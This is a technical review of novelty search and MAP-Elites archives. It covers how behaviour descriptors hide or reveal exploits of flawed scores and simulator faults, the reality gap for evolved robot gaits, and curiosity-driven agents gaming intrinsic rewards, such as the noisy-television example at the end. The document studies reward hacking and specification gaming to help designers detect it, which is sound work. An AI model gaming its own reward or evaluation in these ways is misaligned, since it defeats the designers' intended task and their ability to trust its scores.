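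Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, disputes the claim that novelty search has no objective and spreads out indefinitely. In Wiegand's analysis, the objective is for the archive as a whole to cover as much of the space as possible while its members stay well apart. The experiments used an unlimited five-dimensional space. With two parents and eight children per generation, the archive soon stopped covering more of the space, although it kept gaining points. All seven versions with a separate population met Wiegand's test for convergence within 500 generations. A version that drew its parents from the archive took longer.

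These searches were deliberately simple. They had at most 16 parents, made small mutations and measured distances between genomes instead of behaviours, so the results don't show how often a practical novelty search stalls. But a search that has stalled won't find an exploit outside the area it has covered, however long it runs. Bowman and Grindrod tried choosing parents only from recent additions to the archive, which tend to lie near its edge. This made the archive grow more efficiently, but too strong a preference for recent additions left holes in the middle. The choice of parents could therefore determine whether a search misses distant exploits or nearby ones.

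### Minimal criteria and mixed scores

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed *minimal-criteria novelty search* to reduce the space of behaviours. A candidate has to pass a basic test before it can breed, and those that pass are selected for novelty. They took the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. In the maze without outer walls, the test might require a robot to finish inside the original boundary.

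A minimal criterion can also make an exploit harder to reach, even if it uses the flawed score. Suppose again that the first three changes towards the toy exploit reduce the score to 70, 60 and 50. If candidates need at least 55 to breed, those with three changes can't. The search then has to make the last two changes together, which happens in about 1 child in 6,600, compared with 1 in 135 for the last change alone. But the finished exploit would easily pass the test, and the same rule would make any legitimate solution behind a similar valley harder to reach. A test that checks the task directly, such as whether a schedule includes every transaction, would also reject the finished exploit.

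Other methods use novelty alongside the score. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this novelty-augmented optimization, defined as selection on a weighted sum of the two. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley describe Jean-Baptiste Mouret's 2009 replication of the maze experiment, in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest but novelty and score together gave more exact solutions. Cuccu and Gomez also improved the results of a score-driven population by using novelty to keep it varied.

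The gains from novelty can be modest. *Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) evolved neural networks to test the code of two computer games by playing them. Novelty was a secondary criterion that helped choose between candidates with similar scores. It raised the average share of code that the tests reached from 79.5 to 82.7 per cent in one game and from 45.8 to 48.0 per cent in the other. The researchers had picked these games because they expected novelty to help.

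Any mixture of score and novelty brings back some of the incentive to exploit the score. Suppose both run from 0 to 1 and count equally. A common exploit with a score of 1 and a novelty of 0.1 averages 0.55, while an unusual legitimate solution with a score of 0.8 and a novelty of 0.5 averages 0.65. The legitimate solution ranks higher as long as it stays unusual. If the designer adds the raw score instead, and an exploit scores ten billion, novelty has no practical effect.

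### Exploits that nobody scores

Pure novelty search doesn't use a fitness score for selection, so it can produce an exploit whose score nobody reads. Lehman and Stanley did check whether each maze robot reached the target, because they had to know when to stop the search. Such a check is itself a proxy, and an exploit can pass it without solving the task.

Some searches have no target against which to check the results. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses novelty search to find out what a swarm of simple robots can do. The software then groups the stored behaviours into clusters and shows the resulting behaviours to the user. A rare behaviour made possible by a simulator fault might end up in a cluster with more ordinary ones, and the user might never see it. *BEACON* (2024), a method for reducing the number of experiments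 novelty search needs, measures success by the share of behaviour regions the search has reached, so a region reached through a fault counts as much as any other.

A designer may use the score only later, to pick one solution from an archive of thousands. If the designer scores them all and takes the highest, a single exploit is enough to win, even though it never spread and the search never favoured it for its score. It could have been in the archive since early in the run.

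## Behaviour descriptors and which exploits they reveal

Novelty search compares solutions by their behaviour descriptors, which leave out almost everything the solutions do. In *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms*, Grillotti and Cully (2022) simulated a six-legged robot for three seconds at a time and recorded 540 numbers per run, with 30 measurements from each of 18 data streams. A descriptor that gives only the robot's final position on the floor contains two numbers.

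A behaviour descriptor is a function *b* that maps a solution *x* to a short list of numbers, *b*(*x*). The function is many-to-one, so different solutions can have the same descriptor. If the descriptor is a robot's final position, for example, it is the same whether the robot walks to a spot, crawls there or drags itself there on its side. Designers want some of this overlap, because a search that treated every tiny difference as new would waste most of its effort. But an exploit can also have the same descriptor as a legitimate solution, and then the search treats them as the same behaviour.

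### What happens to an exploit in an archive

The effects of merging are easiest to follow in *quality-diversity* search, which looks for a collection of solutions that behave differently and each score well among their like. The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The designer chooses a descriptor, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides its possible values into a grid of cells. The search places some random solutions in their cells, then repeats four steps:

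1. Pick a filled cell at random and make an altered copy of its solution.
2. Run the copy to get its score and its descriptor.
3. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
4. Store the copy there if the cell is empty or the copy outscores the occupant, and discard the loser.

The solution stored in a cell is its *elite*. Suppose cell A holds a legitimate solution that scores 80 and cell B is empty when the search produces an exploit.

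| Exploit lands in | Exploit's score | Cell A then holds | Cell B then holds | The designer can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell B | Any | Honest solution | Exploit | Both |
| Cell A | 100 | Exploit | Nothing | Only the exploit |
| Cell A | 60 | Honest solution | Nothing | Only the honest solution |

An exploit that lands in an empty cell survives, however low its score, until a higher-scoring solution lands there. An exploit that outscores an honest solution in the same cell replaces it. The designer loses only one honest solution at first, and because MAP-Elites picks parents regardless of score, the exploit gets no more children than any other elite. But it can still spread if it works at many descriptor values. In a grid of heights and weights, if a simulator fault helps robots of every size, the exploit's descendants could replace the honest elites one cell at a time until none remained.

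An exploit that scores lower than its cell's elite is discarded at once and leaves no descendants. The archive then shows no sign of the exploit, but the loophole remains, and a later search might find a version that scores higher.

Some archives have no grid. They accept any solution whose descriptor is far enough from all those already stored, while a solution that falls closer has to compete with its nearest neighbour. The minimum distance plays the same role as cell width in a grid.

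### One exploit under three descriptors

Researchers have used several descriptors for the same six-legged robot. Grillotti and Cully explain that the robot's final position suits navigation, because the archive then holds ways to reach many places. The share of time each foot touches the ground suits recovery from damage, because the archive holds many ways to walk fast. Another descriptor records how the robot holds its body.

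In a made-up example, a simulator fault lets a six-legged robot glide by vibrating all its feet against the floor. The robot's score is the distance it covers per unit of energy, and it scores 70 by gliding.

| Descriptor | The glider shares a cell with | Best honest score there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final position | Walkers that finish at the same spot, which is hard to reach | 60 | The glider replaces the best walker |
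| Foot contact | Robots that never lift a foot and so go nowhere | 0 | The glider stays and looks odd |
| Body height and orientation | All robots that walk level at normal height | 80 | The search discards the glider |

The exploit and its score are the same in every row. A designer who used foot contact as the descriptor would see an efficient robot whose feet never leave the ground, which should prompt questions, but one who used body height and orientation would never learn about the glider.

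No descriptor in the table is best for every exploit. If the fault instead let robots slide on their backs, body orientation would put the sliders in a cell that no walker could enter. Foot contact would put them in the same cell as robots that walk on their elbows, since neither kind touches the ground with its feet, and the archive would keep only the higher-scoring exploit.

Grillotti and Cully found a similar effect in real searches. They evolved archives with one descriptor and then sorted the contents by another. Archives evolved for a variety of final positions covered fewer patterns of foot contact than archives whose descriptors the software had learned from all the sensor data. They suggest this happened because nothing in the search rewarded keeping different gaits that led to the same place.

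### Experiments that change the descriptor

Lehman and Stanley lengthened the maze descriptor to 400 numbers, which made little difference. They also made it coarser by laying a grid over the hard maze and treating all robots that finished in the same square as identical. They tested 24 grids, from 2 × 2 squares to about 17 million × 17 million, with 40 runs each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The worst grid, with 16 squares, needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as the original descriptor.

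They then used the score as the descriptor, so robots counted as alike if they finished at the same distance from the target. Novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, compared with 39 when the descriptor was the finishing position. A coarse grid merges robots that finish near each other, while the score merges robots that finish in different parts of the maze and may have very different prospects of solving it. Success therefore depended more on which behaviours the descriptor merged than on how many it could distinguish.

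These experiments measured how well novelty search reached a target, and a descriptor that helps with that can still be poor at revealing exploits. The grid of four squares was enough to guide novelty search to the target, but a MAP-Elites archive with four cells would store only four solutions, and nearly every exploit would fall in the same cell as some other solution.

In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson define a solution's potential as the probability that its descendants will reach each level of fitness. They argue that a descriptor should merge solutions with similar potential and separate those with different potential.

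The test used a grid of 100 by 100 squares. Each candidate consisted of four points that started in one corner. The task was to move the first point to the opposite corner, and the other three made no difference. Each version was run 70 times, with up to two million evaluations per run.

| Descriptor | Result |
|---|---|
| All four points | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| The relevant point and two irrelevant ones | 21 of 70 runs failed |
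| The relevant point only | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| The relevant point, merging squares with equal potential | 27,427 evaluations on average |
| The relevant point, merging squares with unequal potential | 64 of 70 runs failed |

The last two descriptors distinguish the same number of behaviours. Both treat each square as the same as its mirror image across a diagonal of the grid. In the successful version, mirror-image squares are equally far from the target. In the other, the target is the mirror image of the starting corner, so the descriptor can't distinguish a solution that reaches the target from one that has never moved. If the target were an exploit, runs using this descriptor would have missed it more than nine times in ten.

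Larger cells also slowed the search. When mutation could move a point up to three squares in each direction, the search slowed sharply as cells grew from two squares wide to five. With mutations of up to six squares, the slowdown came between widths of five and ten. When a cell is wider than a mutation can cross, moves within it add no novelty, so the search wanders at random and may take a long time to reach an exploit in the next cell.

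Kistemaker and Whiteson also compared two descriptors in three robot mazes. One recorded the robot's final position, and the other its position at eight moments during the attempt. Final position worked better in the medium maze, and the two worked about equally well in the hard maze. Contrary to their prediction, final position was much worse in a new star-shaped maze. They suspected the cause was the maze's narrow corridors, where many robots got stuck in almost the same place after taking different routes. They concluded that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the problem itself.

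### Learned descriptors

A designer can have software learn the descriptor instead of choosing it by hand. Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, tested AURORA, a method that does this with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress a large set of data into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. AURORA uses those numbers as the descriptor. It alternates between searching for new solutions and retraining the network on the data from everything in the archive. After each retraining, it recalculates all the stored descriptors.

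In the six-legged robot task, AURORA received an overhead picture of the robot at the end of each attempt and reduced its 12,288 numbers to a descriptor of ten by default. Over 20 runs, it reached nearly as many final positions as a search that used final position as its descriptor. It also found a wider range of final body orientations whenever its descriptor had more than two numbers. The pictures showed the robot's orientation, so AURORA could find this variety without anyone asking for it. In some runs, the robot rolled onto its back.

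Rolling over is sometimes the intended behaviour. In Grillotti and Cully's 2022 experiments, the robot's task was to end up on its back in as many ways as possible. The descriptor can separate robots that roll over from those that don't, but whether rolling over is an exploit depends only on the designer's goal.

AURORA could therefore give an exploit its own place in the archive even if nobody anticipated it, as long as the exploit shows up in the data. A picture taken at the end of an attempt doesn't record how the robot got there, so if the glider in the earlier example ended in an ordinary stance, it would look like any other walker.

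The descriptor can also miss an exploit that is in the data. The autoencoder learns by reducing its average error over the whole archive, so a feature that appears in one solution out of 5,000 has little influence on what it learns. Grillotti and Cully tried a rule for choosing parents that favours the solutions the network rebuilds worst, which could well include a rare exploit. In the six-legged robot task, the range of final positions covered with this rule fell significantly after 5,000 rounds. They suspect that the rule filled the archive with outliers, which then made the network worse.

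Learned descriptors can also fill much of an archive with solutions that differ only in ways that don't matter. Suppose an archive has room for 5,000 solutions, and the descriptor picks up two irrelevant features, each with ten distinguishable values. Every relevant behaviour could then appear in 100 versions, leaving room for only 50 relevant behaviours. An exploit that differed slightly from one of those 50 might not be kept.

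Grillotti and Cully's 2022 method, RUDA, addresses this by making the archive denser around solutions that are useful for a task. Every ten rounds, it picks useful solutions from the archive, such as the ten robots that moved furthest forward, and adds them to a list. New solutions that resemble those on the list can then enter the archive more easily. On the forward-movement task, RUDA's archives covered fewer patterns of foot contact overall than AURORA's, but more among robots that moved at least 1.4 metres.

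This could help or hinder a designer looking for exploits. An exploit that moves the robot furthest would get onto the list, and the archive would then fill with variations on it, making it hard to overlook. Lower-scoring exploits would have less room than under AURORA.

Learned descriptors seem to work almost as well as ones chosen in advance. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that AURORA, which learns its descriptor, performed only slightly worse than MAP-Elites with a predefined one. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives descriptors from how often a controller visits each situation and what it does there. In principle this record fully describes the controller's behaviour, but the method keeps only the few dimensions along which behaviour varies most, so it could still miss a rare exploit.

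Language models can now write descriptors as well. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a model to choose four moments in a simulation, such as the gripper's first contact with an object, and to write code that extracts information at each. These descriptors would miss an exploit that happened between those moments and left no trace at any of them. Descriptors based on trained classifiers can inherit biases from their training data, as *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out. A classifier trained only on legitimate solutions might give an exploit the label of whatever it most resembles.

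### Can an archive serve as an audit?

*Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* observes that the score in evolutionary robotics usually rewards a robot for achieving the task and ignores how it does so. A descriptor can record how the robot achieves the task, so a designer could audit an archive by checking its cells for solutions that score well in suspicious ways.

One objection is that the designer has to know what to look for before choosing the descriptor. In the cache-eviction task, a descriptor that recorded how much memory each program kept would have put the exploit in the cell for 100 per cent. But a designer who thought of measuring this could instead have made the evaluator reject programs that kept too much.

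The objection is only partly right, because choosing a descriptor takes less knowledge than writing a check. Kistemaker and Whiteson note that a designer has to know which features of behaviour affect the score, but not how. For example, a designer has to set a limit to check memory use, but only has to measure it to use it as a descriptor. A memory descriptor would also have kept the exploit from replacing legitimate programs that used less memory.

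A designer can also look for exploits by predicting which cells legitimate solutions can't fill. Mouret and Clune point out that some cells may stay empty because no solution can have those features, for example if physical laws rule out a certain combination of height and weight. If the search fills a cell that the designer believed impossible, either the designer was wrong about legitimate solutions or the simulator has a fault. The elbow-walking robot was noticed this way, although the researchers hadn't chosen foot contact as a descriptor to catch it. An empty cell is much weaker evidence about what is possible, because the search may have failed to reach it.

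But this works only for exploits that look unusual in the features the designer measured. Adding features to a grid soon becomes impractical, because with ten divisions per feature, two features need 100 cells and six need a million.

Using several descriptors in turn avoids such a large grid. Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, found that using several measures of similarity in one run improved performance and removed the need to choose the best one. Switching between the measures worked better than averaging them. Averaging could also hide an exploit. If an exploit differs from intended solutions by 1 on one measure and by 0 on three others, its average difference is only 0.25. With switching, the full difference would count whenever the search used the first measure, but the exploit might not survive while the search used the others.

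A designer can also record the sensor data from every candidate, including those the archive rejects, and sort them by other descriptors after the run. For 250,000 candidates with 540 numbers each, this would take about half a gigabyte. The record would include exploits that lost their cells to higher-scoring honest solutions, and honest solutions that lost theirs to exploits. It would not include exploits the search never produced, and the original descriptor influences which exploits the search produces.

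## Unintended gaits and simulator errors in MAP-Elites robot archives

The elbow-walking gait came from an archive built to control a real robot. Researchers have run gaits from this and several similar archives on physical robots, so there is some evidence about which odd gaits work outside the simulator.

### The MAP-Elites algorithm

In the pseudocode that Mouret and Clune give for MAP-Elites, the archive consists of two tables with one entry per cell, *X* for solutions and *P* for their scores. The first *G* candidates are random, and each later one is an altered copy of a stored solution. The algorithm simulates each candidate x′ to get its descriptor b′ and its score p′. It then stores x′ in X(b′) and p′ in P(b′) if

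P(b′) is empty or P(b′) < p′

Otherwise it discards x′. The algorithm compares only simulated scores and doesn't re-run stored solutions, so a score that is too high, whether through a simulator error or one lucky run, stays in the table until a higher one replaces it.

### The hexapod archive

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to help a six-legged robot with three motors per leg keep walking after damage. The controller moved each leg in a repeating one-second cycle. Six parameters per leg, 36 in all, set the size, timing and shape of the movements. Each parameter could take 21 values, so there were more than 10^47 possible controllers.

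The score was the distance the simulated robot moved in a set direction in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of that time each of the six feet spent on the ground. Each share could be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which gave 15,625 (5^6) cells.

The search began with 400 random controllers and ran for 40 million evaluations. Each parameter had a 5 per cent chance of being redrawn at random when a controller was copied, so a copy usually differed from its parent in one or two parameters. Building one archive took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and produced about 13,000 gaits. In a separate comparison with 20 million evaluations each, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells and random controllers filled about 8,600. The MAP-Elites gaits averaged 0.22 metres per second, compared with 0.06 for the random controllers.

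All these simulations used an intact robot. They can still guide a damaged one because gaits that hardly use the broken part should work much as before, an assumption that *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) calls the transferability hypothesis. When the real robot's speed dropped, it searched the archive in four steps:

1. Choose a gait with a high predicted speed. At first, the predictions are the simulated speeds.
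2. Walk with it for five seconds and measure the distance with an on-board camera.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait, and for others with similar foot contact.
4. Repeat until the best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues ran this procedure 240 times, using eight archives and six states of the robot. With no damage, it typically took three trials and found a gait of 0.32 metres per second, compared with 0.24 for a standard hand-designed gait. With a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, or two missing legs, it typically took eight trials, or about a minute. The resulting speeds were 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, while the hand-designed gait reached 0.05 at most.

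### The elbow gait

One of the 15,625 cells was for gaits in which all six feet touched the ground 0 per cent of the time. The researchers assumed that no gait could fill it, but the search found one. When they watched the video, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was crawling on its elbows with its feet in the air.

The robot's feet could touch the ground briefly at the start without affecting the result. Lehman and colleagues explain that the measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second to record the settled gait rather than the starting position. The coarse grid may also have hidden some contact. If the software rounded each foot's share of time on the ground to the nearest of the five values, a foot could touch the ground for up to an eighth of the time and still count as 0 per cent.

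The gait doesn't look like an exploit, because the score rewarded forward movement and the robot did move forward. The descriptor was accurate too, since the feet were off the ground. The researchers were wrong to assume that a robot can't walk without its feet touching the ground. Lehman and colleagues accordingly list the gait among unexpected but valid solutions, separately from cases where evolution used a software bug.

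That classification depends on the goal, which nobody had fully stated. If a damaged robot only has to get out of a collapsed building, crawling on its elbows is a valid solution. If it also has to see where it is going with a camera mounted on top, as this robot's was, the gait is nearly useless and its score is misleading. Lehman and colleagues describe the gait only in simulation. The simulated physics may well be sound, but elbows scraping along a floor involve friction and contact, which simulators of legged robots model poorly.

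Another MAP-Elites archive in their collection contains behaviors that conflict more clearly with the experimenters' intentions. A simulated robot arm had to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled its gripper to see what the arm could do without grasping. The search found ways to hit the box at an angle that forced the gripper open, after which the arm held the box firmly and carried it around. A real gripper might open the same way, or it might break.

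Cully and colleagues also built archives that sorted gaits by the robot's body orientation, in which the elbow gait would have been harder to notice. That descriptor recorded how often the robot tilted in each direction by more than about one degree, so a robot on its back could share a cell with one that leaned slightly to one side.

### Unintended, unreal and fragile gaits

A gait that surprises its designers may be valid but unintended, may rely on a simulator error, or may simply be fragile. The differences show up when the gait leaves the simulator:

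| Kind of gait | In the simulator | On a real robot in matching conditions | On a real robot in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid but unintended | Works | Works | May well work |
| Relies on a simulator error | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Fragile | Works | Works | Often fails |

Lehman and colleagues describe a pure simulator error in a search that wasn't building an archive. The simulator's time steps were too large, so a creature's body could sink into the ground between steps. The collision software then pushed it back out. Creatures evolved to vibrate so that these pushes moved them across the floor. No real robot could move like this, and a smaller time step would expose the error without a hardware test.

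A fragile gait can fail when conditions change, even if the simulator is correct about the conditions it simulates. The press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals* describes a gait that the researchers had prepared for a visit by prominent scientists and tested many times on the real robot. The day before the visit, the university waxed the floor, and the gait stopped working. The robot searched its archive again and was walking within a few minutes.

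A single failed trial doesn't show whether a gait is fragile or relies on a simulator error. If a foot slips, the simulator may have the laws of friction wrong, or it may have them right but assume a rougher floor. A designer can fix a mismatched floor by changing one number in the simulator or the floor itself, but fixing the laws of friction requires a better simulator. Some gaits also belong in more than one row of the table. The elbow gait, for example, could turn out to be both unintended and fragile.

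### How much speed is lost on real robots

The reality gap is the difference between a simulation and the real world. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) traces it to how simulators model movement, sensing, motors and the design of the whole system.

The most thorough measurements, reported in *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013), come from a four-legged robot and an ordinary objective-driven search. The researchers evolved gaits with two parameters and scored them by the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the real robot, a loss of about two thirds. The real distances varied so much (a standard deviation of 425 millimetres) that some gaits must have kept much of their speed while others barely moved.

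Because the gaits had two parameters, the researchers could map the whole range, using 5,500 trials in the simulator and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak, which overlapped part of one of the four. The real robot could travel about 1,500 millimetres, as far as the best gait in simulation. Good gaits that worked on the real robot therefore existed, but the search often climbed a peak that existed only in simulation.

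For the hexapod, the loss seems to have been smaller. The fastest gait in an archive reached about 0.40 metres per second in simulation, and the undamaged robot typically ended up with a gait of 0.32. This difference understates the error in the archive, because the robot had already rejected gaits that did badly. The undamaged robot needed at least two trials in nearly every run, so the first gait it tried fell more than 10 per cent short of the best speed still predicted.

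*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), an earlier hexapod study, shows where such errors concentrate in an archive. It used a relative of novelty search to build a collection of gaits that ended at different points around the robot. In runs that used only the simulator, points far from the start and points directly to either side were hard to reach. Most of the gaits stored for those points relied on simulator inaccuracies to make movements that a real robot couldn't.

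Mailer, Nitschke and Raw's *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot* (2021) repeated the damage-recovery experiment with a different six-legged robot and archives of 20,000 and 40,000 cells. On the real robot, the chosen gaits were about twice as fast as the standard gait after one or two legs failed, but slower than in simulation. Even without damage, the robot needed 9 to 12 trials to settle on a gait, compared with two to five for Cully and colleagues' robot. These results come from only six physical experiments.

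This robot's feet slipped on the laboratory's carpet. Mailer and colleagues had set the simulated friction fairly high, at 0.7, so that gaits that dragged the feet would score badly. But the setting also allowed evolved gaits to rely on grip that the real floor didn't provide.

Archives of body designs can fail in a different way. *Evolution of linkages for prototyping of linkage based robots* (2023) describes eight robots built from four kinds of MAP-Elites archive. Six walked, covering about 40 to 80 centimetres in their trials. The other two couldn't walk because their long, frail legs didn't support the weight of the frame.

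Other training methods have the same problem. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), a reinforcement-learning controller did well on a simulated quadruped but moved the real one at only 0.04 metres per second, because it sent the motors rapid, jerky commands. Transfer went better in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), where a robot was trained in simulation to back away from ground that gives way. Without further training, the real robot averaged more than four successes in five trials in three of the four test scenarios and did worst in the fourth, which involved slipping.

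### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the *transferability approach* to steer a search away from gaits that the simulator gets wrong. It adds a second score, which predicts how closely a candidate's simulated behaviour will match its real behaviour. In the quadruped study by Mouret and colleagues, it worked as follows:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits for 200 generations, selecting for both simulated distance and predicted match.
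2. Every 20 generations, run the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot.
3. Measure how far its real path departs from its simulated path.
4. Use all the measurements so far to predict the match for untested gaits. The prediction is an average in which tested gaits count for more if they resemble the untested one in distance covered, body height and final heading.
5. At the end, choose the gait with the highest simulated score among those whose predicted match exceeds a set threshold.

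The approach used about ten real trials and produced gaits that travelled about as far in reality as in simulation. They beat gaits from every alternative tested, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 trials. Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues later applied the approach to a small humanoid in *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*.

Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting how well a gait's simulation matches reality should be easier than predicting the robot's real speed, because a simple rule can often identify a bad simulation. For example, simulated robots sometimes leap unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A program can learn to flag any gait in which the body rises above a certain height without learning how robots walk.

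A drawback of the approach is that the search found gaits that were good in both simulation and reality, but not the best gait in either. The prediction may also rule out a valid but strange gait, such as elbow walking, if it resembles gaits that failed.

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* applied the approach to a whole collection of gaits. A new gait could replace a stored one on quality only if the predicted match between simulation and reality was good enough. In 2.5 hours and 60 trials on the real robot, the search produced about 375 gaits. From each of five runs, the researchers then tested the gait with the best predicted match in each of 30 areas. The typical gait ended 13.5 centimetres from where the simulator had placed it, although the areas were only 20 to 60 centimetres from the start along the robot's path. Every run included a few gaits that missed badly,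 from regions where the predicted match was wrong. The researchers estimated that 100 to 150 of the 375 gaits were usable.

### Correcting the archive with real trials

Cully and colleagues built their archive without any check on transfer and corrected it afterwards. They treated each simulated speed as a first guess, or *prior*, and modelled the difference between simulation and reality. After *t* real trials, the predicted speed of gait *x* is

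μ_t(x) = P(x) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**r** − **s**)

Here P(x) is the simulated speed, **r** lists the measured speeds of the tested gaits, and **s** lists their simulated speeds. The terms **k** and **K** measure how similar the gaits are in foot contact, so a gap between measured and simulated speed in one trial mainly changes the predictions for similar gaits.

One bad trial can rule out a whole family of similar gaits. Suppose the archive predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait, but the robot reaches only 0.10. A second gait has a predicted speed of 0.38, and the only difference is that one foot spends an extra quarter of the time on the ground. With Cully and colleagues' settings, the second gait receives about 75 per cent of the first one's correction, so its prediction falls to about 0.15. The prediction for a gait with very different foot contact stays close to its simulated speed.

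This works well if simulator errors correlate with foot contact. If an error helps gaits of every kind, the robot has to discover it separately in each part of the archive. Real trials also can't recover a legitimate gait that the search discarded because an exploit scored higher. They can only lower the exploit's predicted performance, and the robot then has to try another cell. In tests with a robot arm, Cully and colleagues found two kinds of damage for which the archive lacked suitable movements. The arm reached its target in only 60 per cent of runs with one and 80 per cent with the other.

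The benefit of the prior is less certain than it looks from the headline numbers, because the comparisons were run in simulation. Running them on the robot would have taken months and repeatedly worn it out. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second, compared with 0.20 when every gait started with the same predicted speed and 0.21 when the robot picked gaits from the archive at random. These results show that simulated speeds help a robot deal with a missing leg, but they provide little evidence about errors in the simulator itself.

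Scores from real trials can also have loopholes. When the hexapod flipped over, its camera software could wrongly report that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards. Without a correction, a fall could have counted as the fastest gait. Cully and colleagues therefore set every distance below zero or above two metres to zero. This correction would also give no credit to a gait that travelled well on the robot's back if the camera misread it.

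### Randomised simulation

In 1997 Nick Jakobi proposed hiding the parts of a simulator that don't match reality in an "envelope of noise", so that evolution can't rely on them. Many robotics researchers now use a version called *domain randomisation*. The designer runs each candidate in several simulations that differ in features such as friction, weight or motor strength, and scores it on all of them together. *Versatile Locomotion Skills for Hexapod Robots* (2024) lists this among the promising ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

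Varying the friction would probably have weeded out gaits that worked only at the value of 0.7 that Mailer and colleagues used. Varying friction works less well against an error that every simulation shares. If the time step is always too large, vibrating creatures can sink into the floor whether it is rough or smooth. Mouret and colleagues also object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to vary and by how much, and that these choices are especially hard for legged robots.

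Randomisation takes a lot of computation for a large archive. Running each candidate in ten simulations would increase the number of evaluations from 40 million to 400 million, or reduce the number of candidates to four million if the number of evaluations stayed the same. It can also remove legitimate gaits that are excellent on one kind of floor and poor on others, even if the robot will only use the floor that suits them.

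Evolving gaits on a physical robot would avoid the simulator, but *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) notes that this allows few evaluations and wears out or breaks the robot. Each of Cully and colleagues' real trials took about eight seconds, so 40 million evaluations would take about ten years.

### Filling every cell

The quadruped experiments show that an objective-driven search can also enter regions where the simulator is wrong, but only when the scores lead it there. MAP-Elites searches for the best gait in every cell, including thousands that no engineer would choose. People who build a simulator are likely to check it against ordinary walking, but they have little reason to check the score it calculates for a robot dragging itself along on four knees.

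Gaits that rely on simulator errors also face less competition in unusual cells. If no gait that works without such errors can reach a cell, one that relies on them becomes the elite, however slow it is. This is a likely reason the earlier hexapod study found its unreal gaits in the hardest regions to reach. A high proportion of filled cells, which researchers usually take as a sign of a good archive, may partly reflect simulator errors.

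A designer can exclude some cells or behaviours in advance, but a penalty may not keep them out of the archive. Mailer and colleagues gave a score of zero to any gait in which the robot's body hit the ground or its legs collided, but such a gait can still enter an empty cell and stay until a faster one replaces it. Cully and colleagues instead excluded from their robot arm's archive any position in which the arm hit itself. Either rule works only for problems the designer has thought of. A ban on body contact might have prevented the elbow gait, depending on how the robot rolled over.

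The eight hexapod archives together contained about 100,000 gaits. Even if all 240 runs had used the full 20 real trials allowed, the researchers would have tested fewer than 5 per cent of them. The procedure also favoured gaits with high predicted speeds, so a slow gait in an unusual cell would rarely have been tested, whether or not it exploited a loophole.

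## When novelty, curiosity and diversity scores are gamed

A search that ignores the task's score can't exploit it, but it still needs some other measure to select by. Novelty search uses distance from earlier behaviour, and other methods reward surprise or variety. Designers usually use these measures as proxies for useful exploration, meaning variety that leads to new skills or better solutions.

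A solution can score well on novelty without exploring anything useful. It can vary at random so that no two attempts look alike, change something that doesn't matter, or corrupt the descriptor so that the search records an old behaviour as a new one. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning and language-model training, but those methods also reward difference from other attempts, so the same loopholes could arise in evolution.

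### The noisy television

In reinforcement learning, designers often encourage exploration by adding an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent's own software calculates from its experience. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on intrinsic reward alone. A neural network predicted what would follow each action, and the reward was the squared error of the prediction. Familiar places are easy to predict and so give little reward, which encourages the agent to go elsewhere.

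This proxy often works. The agents never received the game score during training, but one version collected more points than an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games tested. In *Breakout*, for example, knocking out bricks leaves patterns that are harder to predict, while losing brings back the familiar full wall. In a few other games, curious agents did worse than random ones.

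The trouble starts when an outcome is random. The average squared error is then

average reward = (distance between the prediction and the average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

Learning shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose a new corridor gives the agent a reward of 1 on the first visit and half the previous reward on each later visit. The total reward from the corridor can't exceed 2, however often the agent returns. If a television that shows random images gives 0.3 per glance, its total passes 2 after seven glances and keeps growing, so an agent that maximizes this reward will keep watching.

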